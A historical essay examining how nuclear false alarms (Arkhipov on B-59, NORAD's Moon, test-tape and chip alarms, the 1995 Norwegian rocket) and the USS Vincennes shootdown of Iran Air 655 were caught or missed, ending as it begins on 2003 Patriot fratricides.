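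Accounts differ on whether captains could use the nuclear torpedo on their own authority. Arkhipov quoted an instruction that allowed captains to use conventional weapons if the navy's commander-in-chief ordered it or if someone attacked the submarine. The instruction did not cover nuclear weapons, which required a direct order from the defence minister, according to Mozgovoi's book, as summarised in the Southeast Missourian's *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis* (2002). However, according to the National Security Archive's 2012 commentary, captains also received spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull.

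Under the defence minister's rule, nobody on B-59 could authorise a launch, even if three officers agreed. The spoken instructions let the captain decide, but only once the hull had been breached. No account describes the Americans breaching B-59's hull, so Savitsky had no authority to fire under either rule. Arkhipov could have pointed this out without having any special veto, and in the Lawrence Journal-World's version he did.

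Savitsky did need the cooperation of the officer assigned to the nuclear torpedo. According to The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms*, each nuclear torpedo had an officer who guarded it, slept beside it and was the only person carrying the keys needed to load it. The weapon was not fully combat-ready until this officer prepared it. On B-130, the weapon's security officer told Shumkov that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. In Orlov's account of B-59, Savitsky gave the order to the torpedo officer, but Orlov does not record a reply.

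The only evidence so far for a three-officer rule comes from retellings. Russia has not declassified its documents on the deployment, so better evidence could still emerge. If a second officer's consent was required, that officer is more likely to have been the one with the keys than Arkhipov.

### Why Arkhipov's position mattered

Arkhipov was chief of staff of the 69th submarine brigade, which included all four submarines. Peace News calls him the brigade's commander, but Dubivko says the commander was Captain Agafonov, who was travelling on B-4. Arkhipov held the same naval rank as Savitsky, who commanded B-59.

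Drent describes Arkhipov and Savitsky as sharing command, while Plokhy describes Arkhipov as Savitsky's superior. If Arkhipov could overrule Savitsky, as he does in Leonenko's story, he had a full veto. In Orlov's version, he advised Savitsky, the captain, who made the decision.

Even as an adviser, Arkhipov was in a much better position than most of the crew to argue with Savitsky. When Orlov came aboard with instructions to help keep the submarine safe, Savitsky asked him sarcastically how he planned to do it. A young lieutenant on his first long submarine voyage would have found it hard to challenge the captain during an outburst. Arkhipov was an experienced officer of equal rank, so Savitsky could not easily dismiss his objection as ignorance or insubordination.

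### A veto over people

No automated system proposed firing the torpedo. B-59's sonar operators correctly reported ships overhead, but people aboard misinterpreted real explosions and, later, real lights. Arkhipov did not have to doubt a reliability rating, as Petrov did, or reject a label on a screen, so the incident provides no evidence about whether people will resist a machine's output.

The incident bears on how someone can dissent when the people around them share a false belief. Orlov's crewmates thought they were under attack, and everyone aboard was breathing the same bad air and lacked news. Underwater, Arkhipov had heard the same explosions as Savitsky, so he could offer a calmer interpretation but little new information. On the bridge, he could see the Cony's signal lamp, which gave him independent evidence. If Leonenko and Ketov are right, Arkhipov's refusal depended on being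 where he could see something the captain had missed, and on a blocked conning tower that gave him a little more time.

The effect of his rank is harder to isolate. B-130 and B-36 also surfaced under pursuit without firing, and Arkhipov was on neither. This suggests that Soviet captains were generally reluctant to use the weapon, and that Savitsky might have stopped without him. But they surfaced on 30 and 31 October, after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Unlike Savitsky, Dubivko also knew from recent contact with Moscow that fighting had not begun.

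B-130 is a clearer example of a required second consent than B-59. The officer who objected on B-130 relied on a rule about headquarters' permission, and did not need to outrank the captain or persuade him that the Americans were harmless. Requiring more people to agree makes it more likely that someone will refuse, but it offers less protection when they all share the same mistaken belief.

Orlov thought the main danger was an accident involving exhausted men and failing equipment, rather than an unauthorised launch. Joseph Bouchard, a US Navy captain who studied the naval side of the crisis, agreed and cited later cases of warships launching torpedoes by mistake. A rule about who must consent to a launch does little to prevent such accidents.

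## How were the other nuclear false alarms caught?

Petrov and Arkhipov are prominent in popular histories because each seems to have single-handedly kept a mistake from starting a nuclear war. Most nuclear false alarms ended more routinely, after several officers on duty checked the warning against other information. They usually recognized the alarm as false within minutes, although bombers and command aircraft had sometimes begun to move by then.

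### The Moon over Greenland

*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that on 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, warned NORAD of a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. A radar calculates distance by timing the echo of a pulse. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. The equipment can match the old echo to a recent pulse and so calculate a distance that is far too short.

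NORAD went to its highest alert level, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. There are two accounts of how the alarm was recognised as false. Time's *Television Actuals* describes a televised re-creation in which staff considered advising Washington to retaliate, but NORAD's commander decided that the objects were not missiles because the computers showed no launch point and predicted no impact points. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, an officer named Slemon asked where Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon reasoned that the Soviets would not attack the country their leader was visiting.

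Both stories may be true, but they come from popular retellings that give no timings. Neither involves a second sensor. The missing launch points were a flaw in the radar's own data. Khrushchev's whereabouts were evidence independent of the radar, but only of what the Soviets were likely to do. Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles was similar.

### Three levels of conference call

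By 1979 the United States had satellites as well as radars, and four command posts to interpret the data. These were NORAD in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. When data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a conference call. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarms of June 1980 and described the three levels of conference call in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

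In a missile display conference, duty officers compared what their sensors and screens showed. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences, mostly because a sensor had picked up something harmless, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and triggered steps to protect American forces. There were four in the same period. A missile attack conference would have included the president. No real alarm had ever led to one, although President Carter took part in a simulation in October 1977, according to the National Security Archive.

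Each level therefore required more people to take the alarm seriously before it reached anyone who could order retaliation. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call about the alarm. In a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it "a very chilling experience" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer considered a more urgent call that would have brought in Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

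SAC's duty controller could also send bomber crews to start their engines without waiting for a conference, because a missile from a submarine might leave them only minutes to escape.

### A simulated attack on live screens

The alarm of 9 November 1979, in which simulated data filled NORAD's live display, reached the second level. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an account for Carter in which Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds, because some sensors sent data to them directly as well as through NORAD. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on their way.

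Brown wrote that the conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD formally assessed after eight minutes that no attack was under way. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

Accounts disagree about whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that none had. Gulf News, citing The New York Times, reports that missile bases went on low-level alert, and Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had a reason to reassure the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and admitted that the launches of the fighters and the command aircraft needed correction. His account therefore casts doubt on the claim of a full alert.

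NORAD never established exactly how the test data had reached the live system. After four months of tests, its commander, Lieutenant General James Hartinger, wrote in a letter published by the National Security Archive that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test site, which cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office.

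### The chip that typed 2s

The false alarms of June 1980 came from a reliability check. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, the command posts received what looked like attack warnings. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and showed no missiles, and its officers had no display of the messages they were sending.

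On 28 May, false numbers appeared for six seconds at two command posts, and nobody reacted. The fault returned on 3 June. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), an article on Podvig's website, reconstructs the sequence from official records that do not always agree.

| Time in Washington | False display | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC: 2, then 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
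| 2:27 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to start engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC's screen cleared at about this time | Crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon, soon afterwards: 220 land-based missiles that had "already impacted" | The Pentagon called a missile display conference |
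| 2:40 | | NORAD assessed the information as false |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon raised the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally confirmed that there was no attack |
| 2:57–2:58 | | The conference ended, then SAC's alert |

Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, according to Hart and Goldwater's interviews with Air Force personnel. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks. These differences made the fault in June easier to recognise than the one in November, when every screen had shown the same false attack.

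It is harder to explain why the incident then lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater write that the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher conference to end the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The article on Podvig's website calls this explanation "way too generous" and argues that the officers kept following their checklists after they had stopped believing the data. The timeline supports that criticism. Convening the conference led Pacific Command to launch its aircraft, which stayed up for several hours, 11 minutes after NORAD had judged the information false.

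This may also have been the night of Brzezinski's famous phone call. According to Gates, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates places this in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, since that night's alarm began shortly before 2:30 a.m. and SAC's screen showed 200 and then 2,020 missiles. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski was preparing to wake the president over data that the command posts had already rejected. Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes.

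On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings came back. The software NORAD had installed to catch a repeat did not stop them. SAC's crews started their engines again, although everyone now knew the equipment was unreliable. The missile display conference ended four minutes after the first false display, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. The GAO lists a threat assessment conference that day, probably by mistake, because the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, places the alarm below that level.

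NORAD then changed the format of its line checks and installed a screen that showed its outgoing messages. SAC had instructed its duty officer to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, but now required the officer, under most conditions, to first compare NORAD's data with data sent directly by the sensors.

### How well did the system work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because the people in the system had correctly judged the machines' errors. They considered starting the bombers' engines a prudent precaution that was still many steps from an attack. But Charles Bowsher, the head of the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that false events had not stopped.

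Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made a broader criticism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which the National Security Archive summarises. He treats the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that a complex system will produce sooner or later because its parts interact in ways nobody planned. He argues that the officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape were avoiding the lesson that parts of the command system were poorly designed. The events fit this diagnosis well, because a line check generated false attack warnings and a search for the fault set off another alarm.

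Sagan also argues that the outcome depended on lucky timing. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles during one of the alarms, or if there had been a political crisis, officers might have launched the bombers or done worse. In March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a Soviet test of submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands prompted a threat assessment conference on its own, because one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If that test had coincided with the false displays in June, officers could not have said that the sensors were detecting nothing.

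Frequent false alarms also increase the risk of missing a real attack. In the U.S. Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause someone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts, which had seemed confused even after rejecting the June data, could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals.

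### What a second sensor adds

Hart and Goldwater call the pairing of heat-sensing satellites with radars a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American system, because whatever causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other. The sunlit clouds that caused the 1983 satellite alarm did not show up on radar, and the Moon, which once caused a radar alarm, does not produce the engine heat that the satellites detect.

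Suppose two kinds of sensor each gave a false warning in one hour out of a thousand. If the causes were unrelated, both would give one in the same hour only once in a million hours. This helps only if officers can see the sensors' own reports, as they could in 1979 and 1980, and not just a computer's summary.

Checking a warning against radar is a different safeguard from Petrov's judgement. Petrov relied on his knowledge of the software and his beliefs about American strategy, and another officer might have reached a different conclusion. Any trained officer can see that the radars show nothing. The radar check can also confirm a real attack, which refusing to act on a warning cannot do.

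It takes time, however, because radars pick up land-based missiles only several minutes after satellites do. Petrov had to decide within that gap.

A second sensor doesn't help much when the rocket is real and the question is where it is going. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the March 1980 conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then, SAC had changed its readiness and the president's command aircraft had begun to roll.

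### The Norwegian rocket

Russia faced the same problem on 25 January 1995. Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya, off the north-western coast of Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw a large rocket they could not identify, which might have come from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews.

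The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, further up the chain of command than any of the confirmed American cases. Russian nuclear forces reportedly went on high alert for about eight minutes, then stood down once radar showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down 24 minutes after launch. The deciding evidence came from tracking the same object for longer, rather than from a second kind of sensor. Satellites watching the American missile fields could have helped to rule out a mass attack, but not a single missile launched from a submarine.

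How close Yeltsin came to a decision is disputed. He said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A Russian president can authorise a launch through this portable terminal, but leaders can also use it to consult each other and follow a warning, so activating it in response to a scientific rocket does not show that he was about to order anything. He is not known to have issued a preliminary command. Relations with the United States were also far better than in 1983, and one rocket looked nothing like a full attack.

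The sceptics therefore have the better case on Yeltsin's decision, since the system gave him information and time, as its designers intended. It is less reassuring that the alarm reached him at all. Chatham House treats the episode as a lesson in the importance of sharing information, even between countries on friendly terms. Norway had sent information about the launch, but it did not reach the people watching the radar.

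## Why did USS Vincennes fire when its radar data were right?

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter that was diving towards them. Unlike the Russian radar crews in 1995, they had the information they needed, because the ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner accurately since take-off.

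The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), from an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Technicians recovered the radar's measurements and the button presses of most operators from the Aegis tapes. Nobody recorded the crew's main internal voice circuit, so the report relies mostly on memory for what they told each other.

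### Seven minutes

That morning Vincennes had gone to investigate Iranian gunboats that were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. One group of boats fired on Vincennes's helicopter, and at 10:13 Iranian time the cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on them. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used, and flew straight toward the fighting.

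| Iranian time | What Aegis recorded (distances in nautical miles) | What happened in the combat information center |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft at 900 feet, 47 miles away, sending IFF code 6760 | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles; same code | A supervisor reported a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | The ship told headquarters it would fire at 20 miles; an officer suggested a commercial aircraft |
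| 10:22 | 10,000 feet, 20 miles | The captain held fire |
| 10:23 | 11,230 feet, 16 miles | Towards the end of this minute, a petty officer began reporting a falling altitude |
| 10:24:05 | Just over 12,000 feet, about 12 miles, still climbing | The captain turned the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 12,950 feet, 10 miles | The first of two missiles launched |
| 10:24:43 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles | The first missile hit |

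Captain Will Rogers was mostly watching the gunboats. At 10:20 his forward gun jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other one. The deck tilted 32 degrees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Books and equipment fell off the desks and the lights flickered.

Rogers relied on Lieutenant Commander Lustig, the officer beside him, for information about aircraft in the area. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Lustig recommended firing. Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar signals that would confirm it was a fighter. Less than two minutes later, he judged that he could wait no longer, because an F-14 might carry missiles with a range of about 13 miles and his ship's defences became less effective within 10 miles.

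Aegis was effectively in semi-automatic mode, so the airliner would have flown on if the crew had done nothing. No missile could launch until Rogers turned a key and an officer at the air-warfare console completed a series of steps. That officer was inexperienced and kept pressing the wrong buttons, while a colleague pressed the button to request authorisation more than 20 times.

### Where the military code came from

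An aircraft's transponder can reply to an IFF query in several modes. Military aircraft use Mode II, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 throughout, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment. But at about 10:20 Vincennes's identification supervisor reported Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

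The operator had probably picked up a different aircraft. His identification friend or foe (IFF) readout was on a separate unit that received replies from a chosen distance. When he selected the airliner over Bandar Abbas, the unit was set to the airliner's distance at that moment. The symbol on his screen then followed the airliner, but the unit's distance setting stayed the same until someone changed it by hand. He left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds. Radio signals were travelling unusually far in that day's weather, so the ship could have received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

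This is the best-supported proposed cause. The tapes show how long the supervisor kept the airliner selected, and weather data confirm the radio conditions. However, nobody established which aircraft had replied.

The crew had a chance to catch the error. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the officers, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. By then, several people had heard "F-14" on the internal circuit, and some believed that the ship's intelligence team had also reported one, though that team's operator denied it. Another crewman added the label "F-14" to the large screens at the front of the room, which could display a typed label but not an aircraft's altitude. The crew therefore saw the wrong label there without the altitude reading that contradicted it.

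Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the inquiry that the F-14 report was not critical. Local orders required crews to label every track from Iran an assumed enemy, and he thought Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft the same way. This argument is only partly convincing, because the task force commander in Bahrain gave the F-14 identification as one of his reasons for agreeing to the shot. The commander had no usable live data link to check the identification, so his approval added no independent evidence.

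### Why people thought it was descending

Crowe called the altitude error "by far the most puzzling mistake". Fogarty found that the altitudes Rogers heard were correct until about 10:23:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting that it was descending. Three other crew members supported him, though perhaps not independently. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

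Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had confused altitude with range. Range was falling as the aircraft approached, so if the coordinator called out only ranges, or read the wrong line of his display, listeners might have thought the altitude was falling. This would fit the timing, because he was updating the range whenever the circuit was free, but there is no recording to confirm it.

Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet at or before launch, when the airliner was above 12,000 feet. It passed through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Fogarty concluded that the air controllers' supervisor was remembering that later reading, and others may have been too.

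Rogers later offered another explanation, which Dotterway tested against the inquiry's data in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992). Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, which shared data with the cruiser over a radio link, gave it 4131. Aegis automatically matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators. A destroyer then happened to assign 4474 to an American A-6 attack plane more than 100 miles away. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. In his account, someone typed the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and so read out figures for the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

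The tapes support part of this. They show that the number was reassigned and that someone at a fire-control console selected 4474 for five seconds at 10:22. The display would have shown an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the approaching aircraft's speed as 445 and 450 knots. The airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the launch, so those speeds fit the A-6 much better.

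Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up because the data link never had two aircraft under the airliner's track number at once. That doesn't refute Rogers's account, which requires only that one number was used for two aircraft at different times.

The timing is a bigger problem. The system dropped 4474 by about 10:23:45, forty seconds after the crew member selected it. According to Fogarty, the false altitude reports were only starting then, and the coordinator repeated them several times. There is also no testimony from the person at the fire-control console. Dotterway compares the tapes with the altitudes that crew members remembered, but several of those are the suspect 7,800 feet. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article on the same data, treats the swapped numbers as one possible explanation. The swap may have led the crew to think the aircraft was fast and descending, but it can't easily explain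 the reports in the last 20 seconds.

The display made any such error easier to make and harder to notice. An operator's console gave altitude as a number but didn't show whether it was rising or falling, so the operator had to remember an earlier number and compare the two. *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, recounts that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had pushed in the 1970s for an indicator showing the rate of change. He had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, and remembered "literally screaming" at his boss about the indicator. Its absence is well documented, and both Fogarty and Crowe recommended changes to how the ship displayed altitude. However, the missing indicator explains only why a mistake was likely, not why the crew took a climbing aircraft for a descending one rather than the reverse.

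### Did they see what they expected?

Fogarty asked two Navy medical specialists why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who has decided what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking. An attacking F-14 would probably descend, so he may have perceived a descent.

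The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during a sea battle with American ships. The crew also knew what had happened to USS Stark the year before. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners. The crew's training had done little to offset these expectations. The Los Angeles Times' *No Precedent for Airbus's Approach* reports that they had paid little attention in training to unidentified aircraft flying inside a commercial air lane but off its centre.

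The coordinator's behaviour fits the diagnosis quite well, since he remained convinced even after failing to find the military code on a second try. But the specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and they already knew the outcome of the error they were explaining. The theory that people see what they expect could have explained a false report of speed or course just as well. *Machine Failing* argues that later studies undermined this theory and pointed to information overload and awkward displays. These explanations are compatible, since people are more likely to rely on expectation when checking the real figure takes effort.

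### "Possible COMAIR"

At about 10:21, nearly three minutes before Vincennes fired, one officer saw the aircraft climbing slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and correctly told Rogers and Lustig that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else questioned the F-14 identification, and there is no record that anyone asked the officer for his reasons or rechecked the altitude he had been watching.

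A sailor had already checked the published flight schedule and found no match. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the darkness of the room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. The search had only failed to identify the flight, but it seemed to be evidence that the aircraft was not an airliner.

The crew also tried to contact the aircraft, but they could infer little from its silence. Vincennes broadcast warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies, addressing an "unidentified aircraft" or, later, an "Iranian F-14". The pilot was probably busy talking to air traffic control and not listening to either frequency. According to a U.S. Naval Institute case study, the Navy later said that only one warning was clear enough that he could not have thought it was for someone else. USS Sides sent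 it about 40 seconds before the launch.

### The same aircraft from USS Sides

Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and received much the same data. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, heard that the contact was an F-14 and did not dispute it. He ordered his crew to point a missile-guidance radar at the contact. This usually made Iranian military aircraft turn back, but the contact kept coming.

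Carlson nevertheless judged that it was not a threat. It was climbing, it was slow for an attacker, it was not using a radar, and he knew of no F-14 that had ever attacked a ship. Rogers had access to the same four facts. Carlson had misidentified the aircraft but reached the right decision because he relied on its behaviour rather than its identification.

Carlson's task was easier in some ways, because his ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was going to pass Sides instead of flying towards it. He also didn't act on his conclusion. When he heard Rogers announce that he would shoot, he was astonished, but then supposed that the crew of an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard must know something he didn't. Headquarters had just put Sides under Rogers's tactical control, which probably made it harder for Carlson to object.

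Two of Carlson's crew recalled recognising the airliner's code as that of a regular flight and telling the officer in charge of their ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the recognition at almost the moment of launch, while the crew members' statements to Fogarty put it nearly three minutes earlier. In both accounts, the information did not reach Carlson in time. He told the Institute that he might have warned Rogers if it had, and he took some of the blame for not pressing the matter.

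### Was it automation bias?

The crew of Vincennes trusted each other over Aegis, whose main output was correct, whereas automation bias is too much trust in a machine. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used Aegis's data alone. Lustig testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and that he had known the men making the reports to be reliable. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that Lustig would have seen the aircraft's altitude increasing if he had glanced at the console directly in front of him.

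The military IFF code is the exception. The supervisor accepted the code his equipment displayed without checking that the reply came from the aircraft he had selected. This was close to ordinary automation bias, and it started the chain of errors. The ship's radar track was accurate, but its IFF unit was misleading because it displayed a genuine reply in a way that made it look like the airliner's.

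Some critics think the distinction between human and machine error excuses the designers too easily. The Navy concluded that Aegis performed as designed, but that does not establish whether the design was good. According to *Machine Failing*, the builders sent the Navy a specification and got only one meeting of a few hours in response. Before the shootdown, Congress's auditors had gathered evidence that the Navy was testing Aegis in unrealistic conditions, where crews could guess roughly when and from where the mock attacks would come. Richard Pew, a psychologist who testified to Congress about the accident, said that designers decide what to automate before they properly understand how people will work with the system.

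Crowe defended Aegis on the grounds that it had never been meant to identify types of aircraft, which remained a job for human judgement. But he also thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and recommended redesigning the displays.

The crew's central failure was to pass on and accept spoken reports without comparing them with the instruments, and the displays made that comparison harder than it needed to be. "Automation bias" is therefore the wrong label for most of what happened. The crew themselves proposed the mistaken action, and they had no procedure for stopping it when the system's data contradicted them. Crowe later suggested one, in which a senior officer would confirm any important report, such as a descent, that arrived just as the captain was about to fire.

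Rogers had also weakened a check before the ship reached the Gulf, by moving the job of directing air defence from the usual console to the seat beside him. Lustig had to assess the aircraft while speaking to headquarters by radio, and the officer left at the old console was too inexperienced to question what he heard. Crist thought the change had removed a double check, but accepted that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen this.

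### The inquiry and its critics

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, that nobody in the Navy was negligent, and that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. Crist and Crowe agreed that the decision to fire was justified. Crist thought the last altitude report might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought the reports were unlikely to have determined his decision, because Rogers still faced an unidentified aircraft that was approaching and not answering.

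The order of events supports Crowe's account of how the decision began and Crist's account of how it ended. Rogers was still hearing correct altitudes when he announced that he would fire, so the false reports of descent cannot be what first made him see the aircraft as a threat. But he then held his fire at 20 miles, and a report that the aircraft was still climbing might have made him hesitate again.

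Crist gave Lustig a letter of censure for failing to verify what he told the captain. Crowe recommended withdrawing it. He wrote in the public version of the US Department of Defense's report that Lustig was not culpable, and that such a letter was supposed to be private but no longer could be. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, accepted the recommendation in August 1988, and nobody was punished.

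Carlson publicly criticised Vincennes in 1989, writing that other officers had nicknamed the cruiser "Robo Cruiser" for its aggressiveness, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported. The U.S. Naval Institute later made a more detailed case. Vincennes had crossed into Iranian territorial waters before it opened fire, which the public version of the inquiry did not mention. Rogers asked for permission to shoot because the gunboats were closing on him, but according to Aegis data, they turned towards the ship a minute after he received permission. That detail became public only when Crowe testified to Congress in 1992. The helicopter pilot also admitted that he had flown closer to the boats than his orders allowed.

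Rogers said he had gone north to bring the helicopter back under his protection. The Institute's writer doubted this, since the helicopter could fly away three times as fast as the ship could approach. If the critics are right, the gunfight was at least partly avoidable. Fogarty and Crowe treated the noise, distraction and lack of time as conditions Rogers had to cope with, although his own earlier decisions had helped to create them.

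The inquiry's independence was limited too. Fogarty was on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for the operation. Its subordinate headquarters had written the rule about tracks from Iran, and Crist ordered that rule corrected. *Machine Failing* notes that the report never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis.

Fogarty recommended that the Navy study how stress affects crews in ships like Vincennes, and Crist proposed building measures of human performance into battle simulations. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers ran crews through simulated air-defence problems with ambiguous contacts and developed training in how teams pass on information and correct one another. They also built an experimental display that plotted an aircraft's altitude and range over time and listed the evidence for and against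 it being hostile, so that an officer who had settled on "F-14" would see the contrary facts on the same screen.

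## How did Patriot crews come to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft after their displays wrongly showed incoming missiles. They believed the displays, whereas the crew of Vincennes had misreported a correct one. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April a battery in central Iraq shot down a Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Soldiers had a brief chance to prevent each shot, but their training discouraged them from doing so. In the Hornet's case, a precaution meant to give them a second look probably contributed to the launch.

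### A mode designed for nuclear war

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. That was reasonable for a weapon meant to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space, far above any friendly aircraft, in a war where commanders would accept a very high risk of error.

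Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft that turn, descend and sometimes have faulty transponders. Hawley calls its engagement logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Studies he worked on before Patriot entered service supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and in 1984 the Army told the first Patriot users not to switch that mode on. It stayed in the system because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

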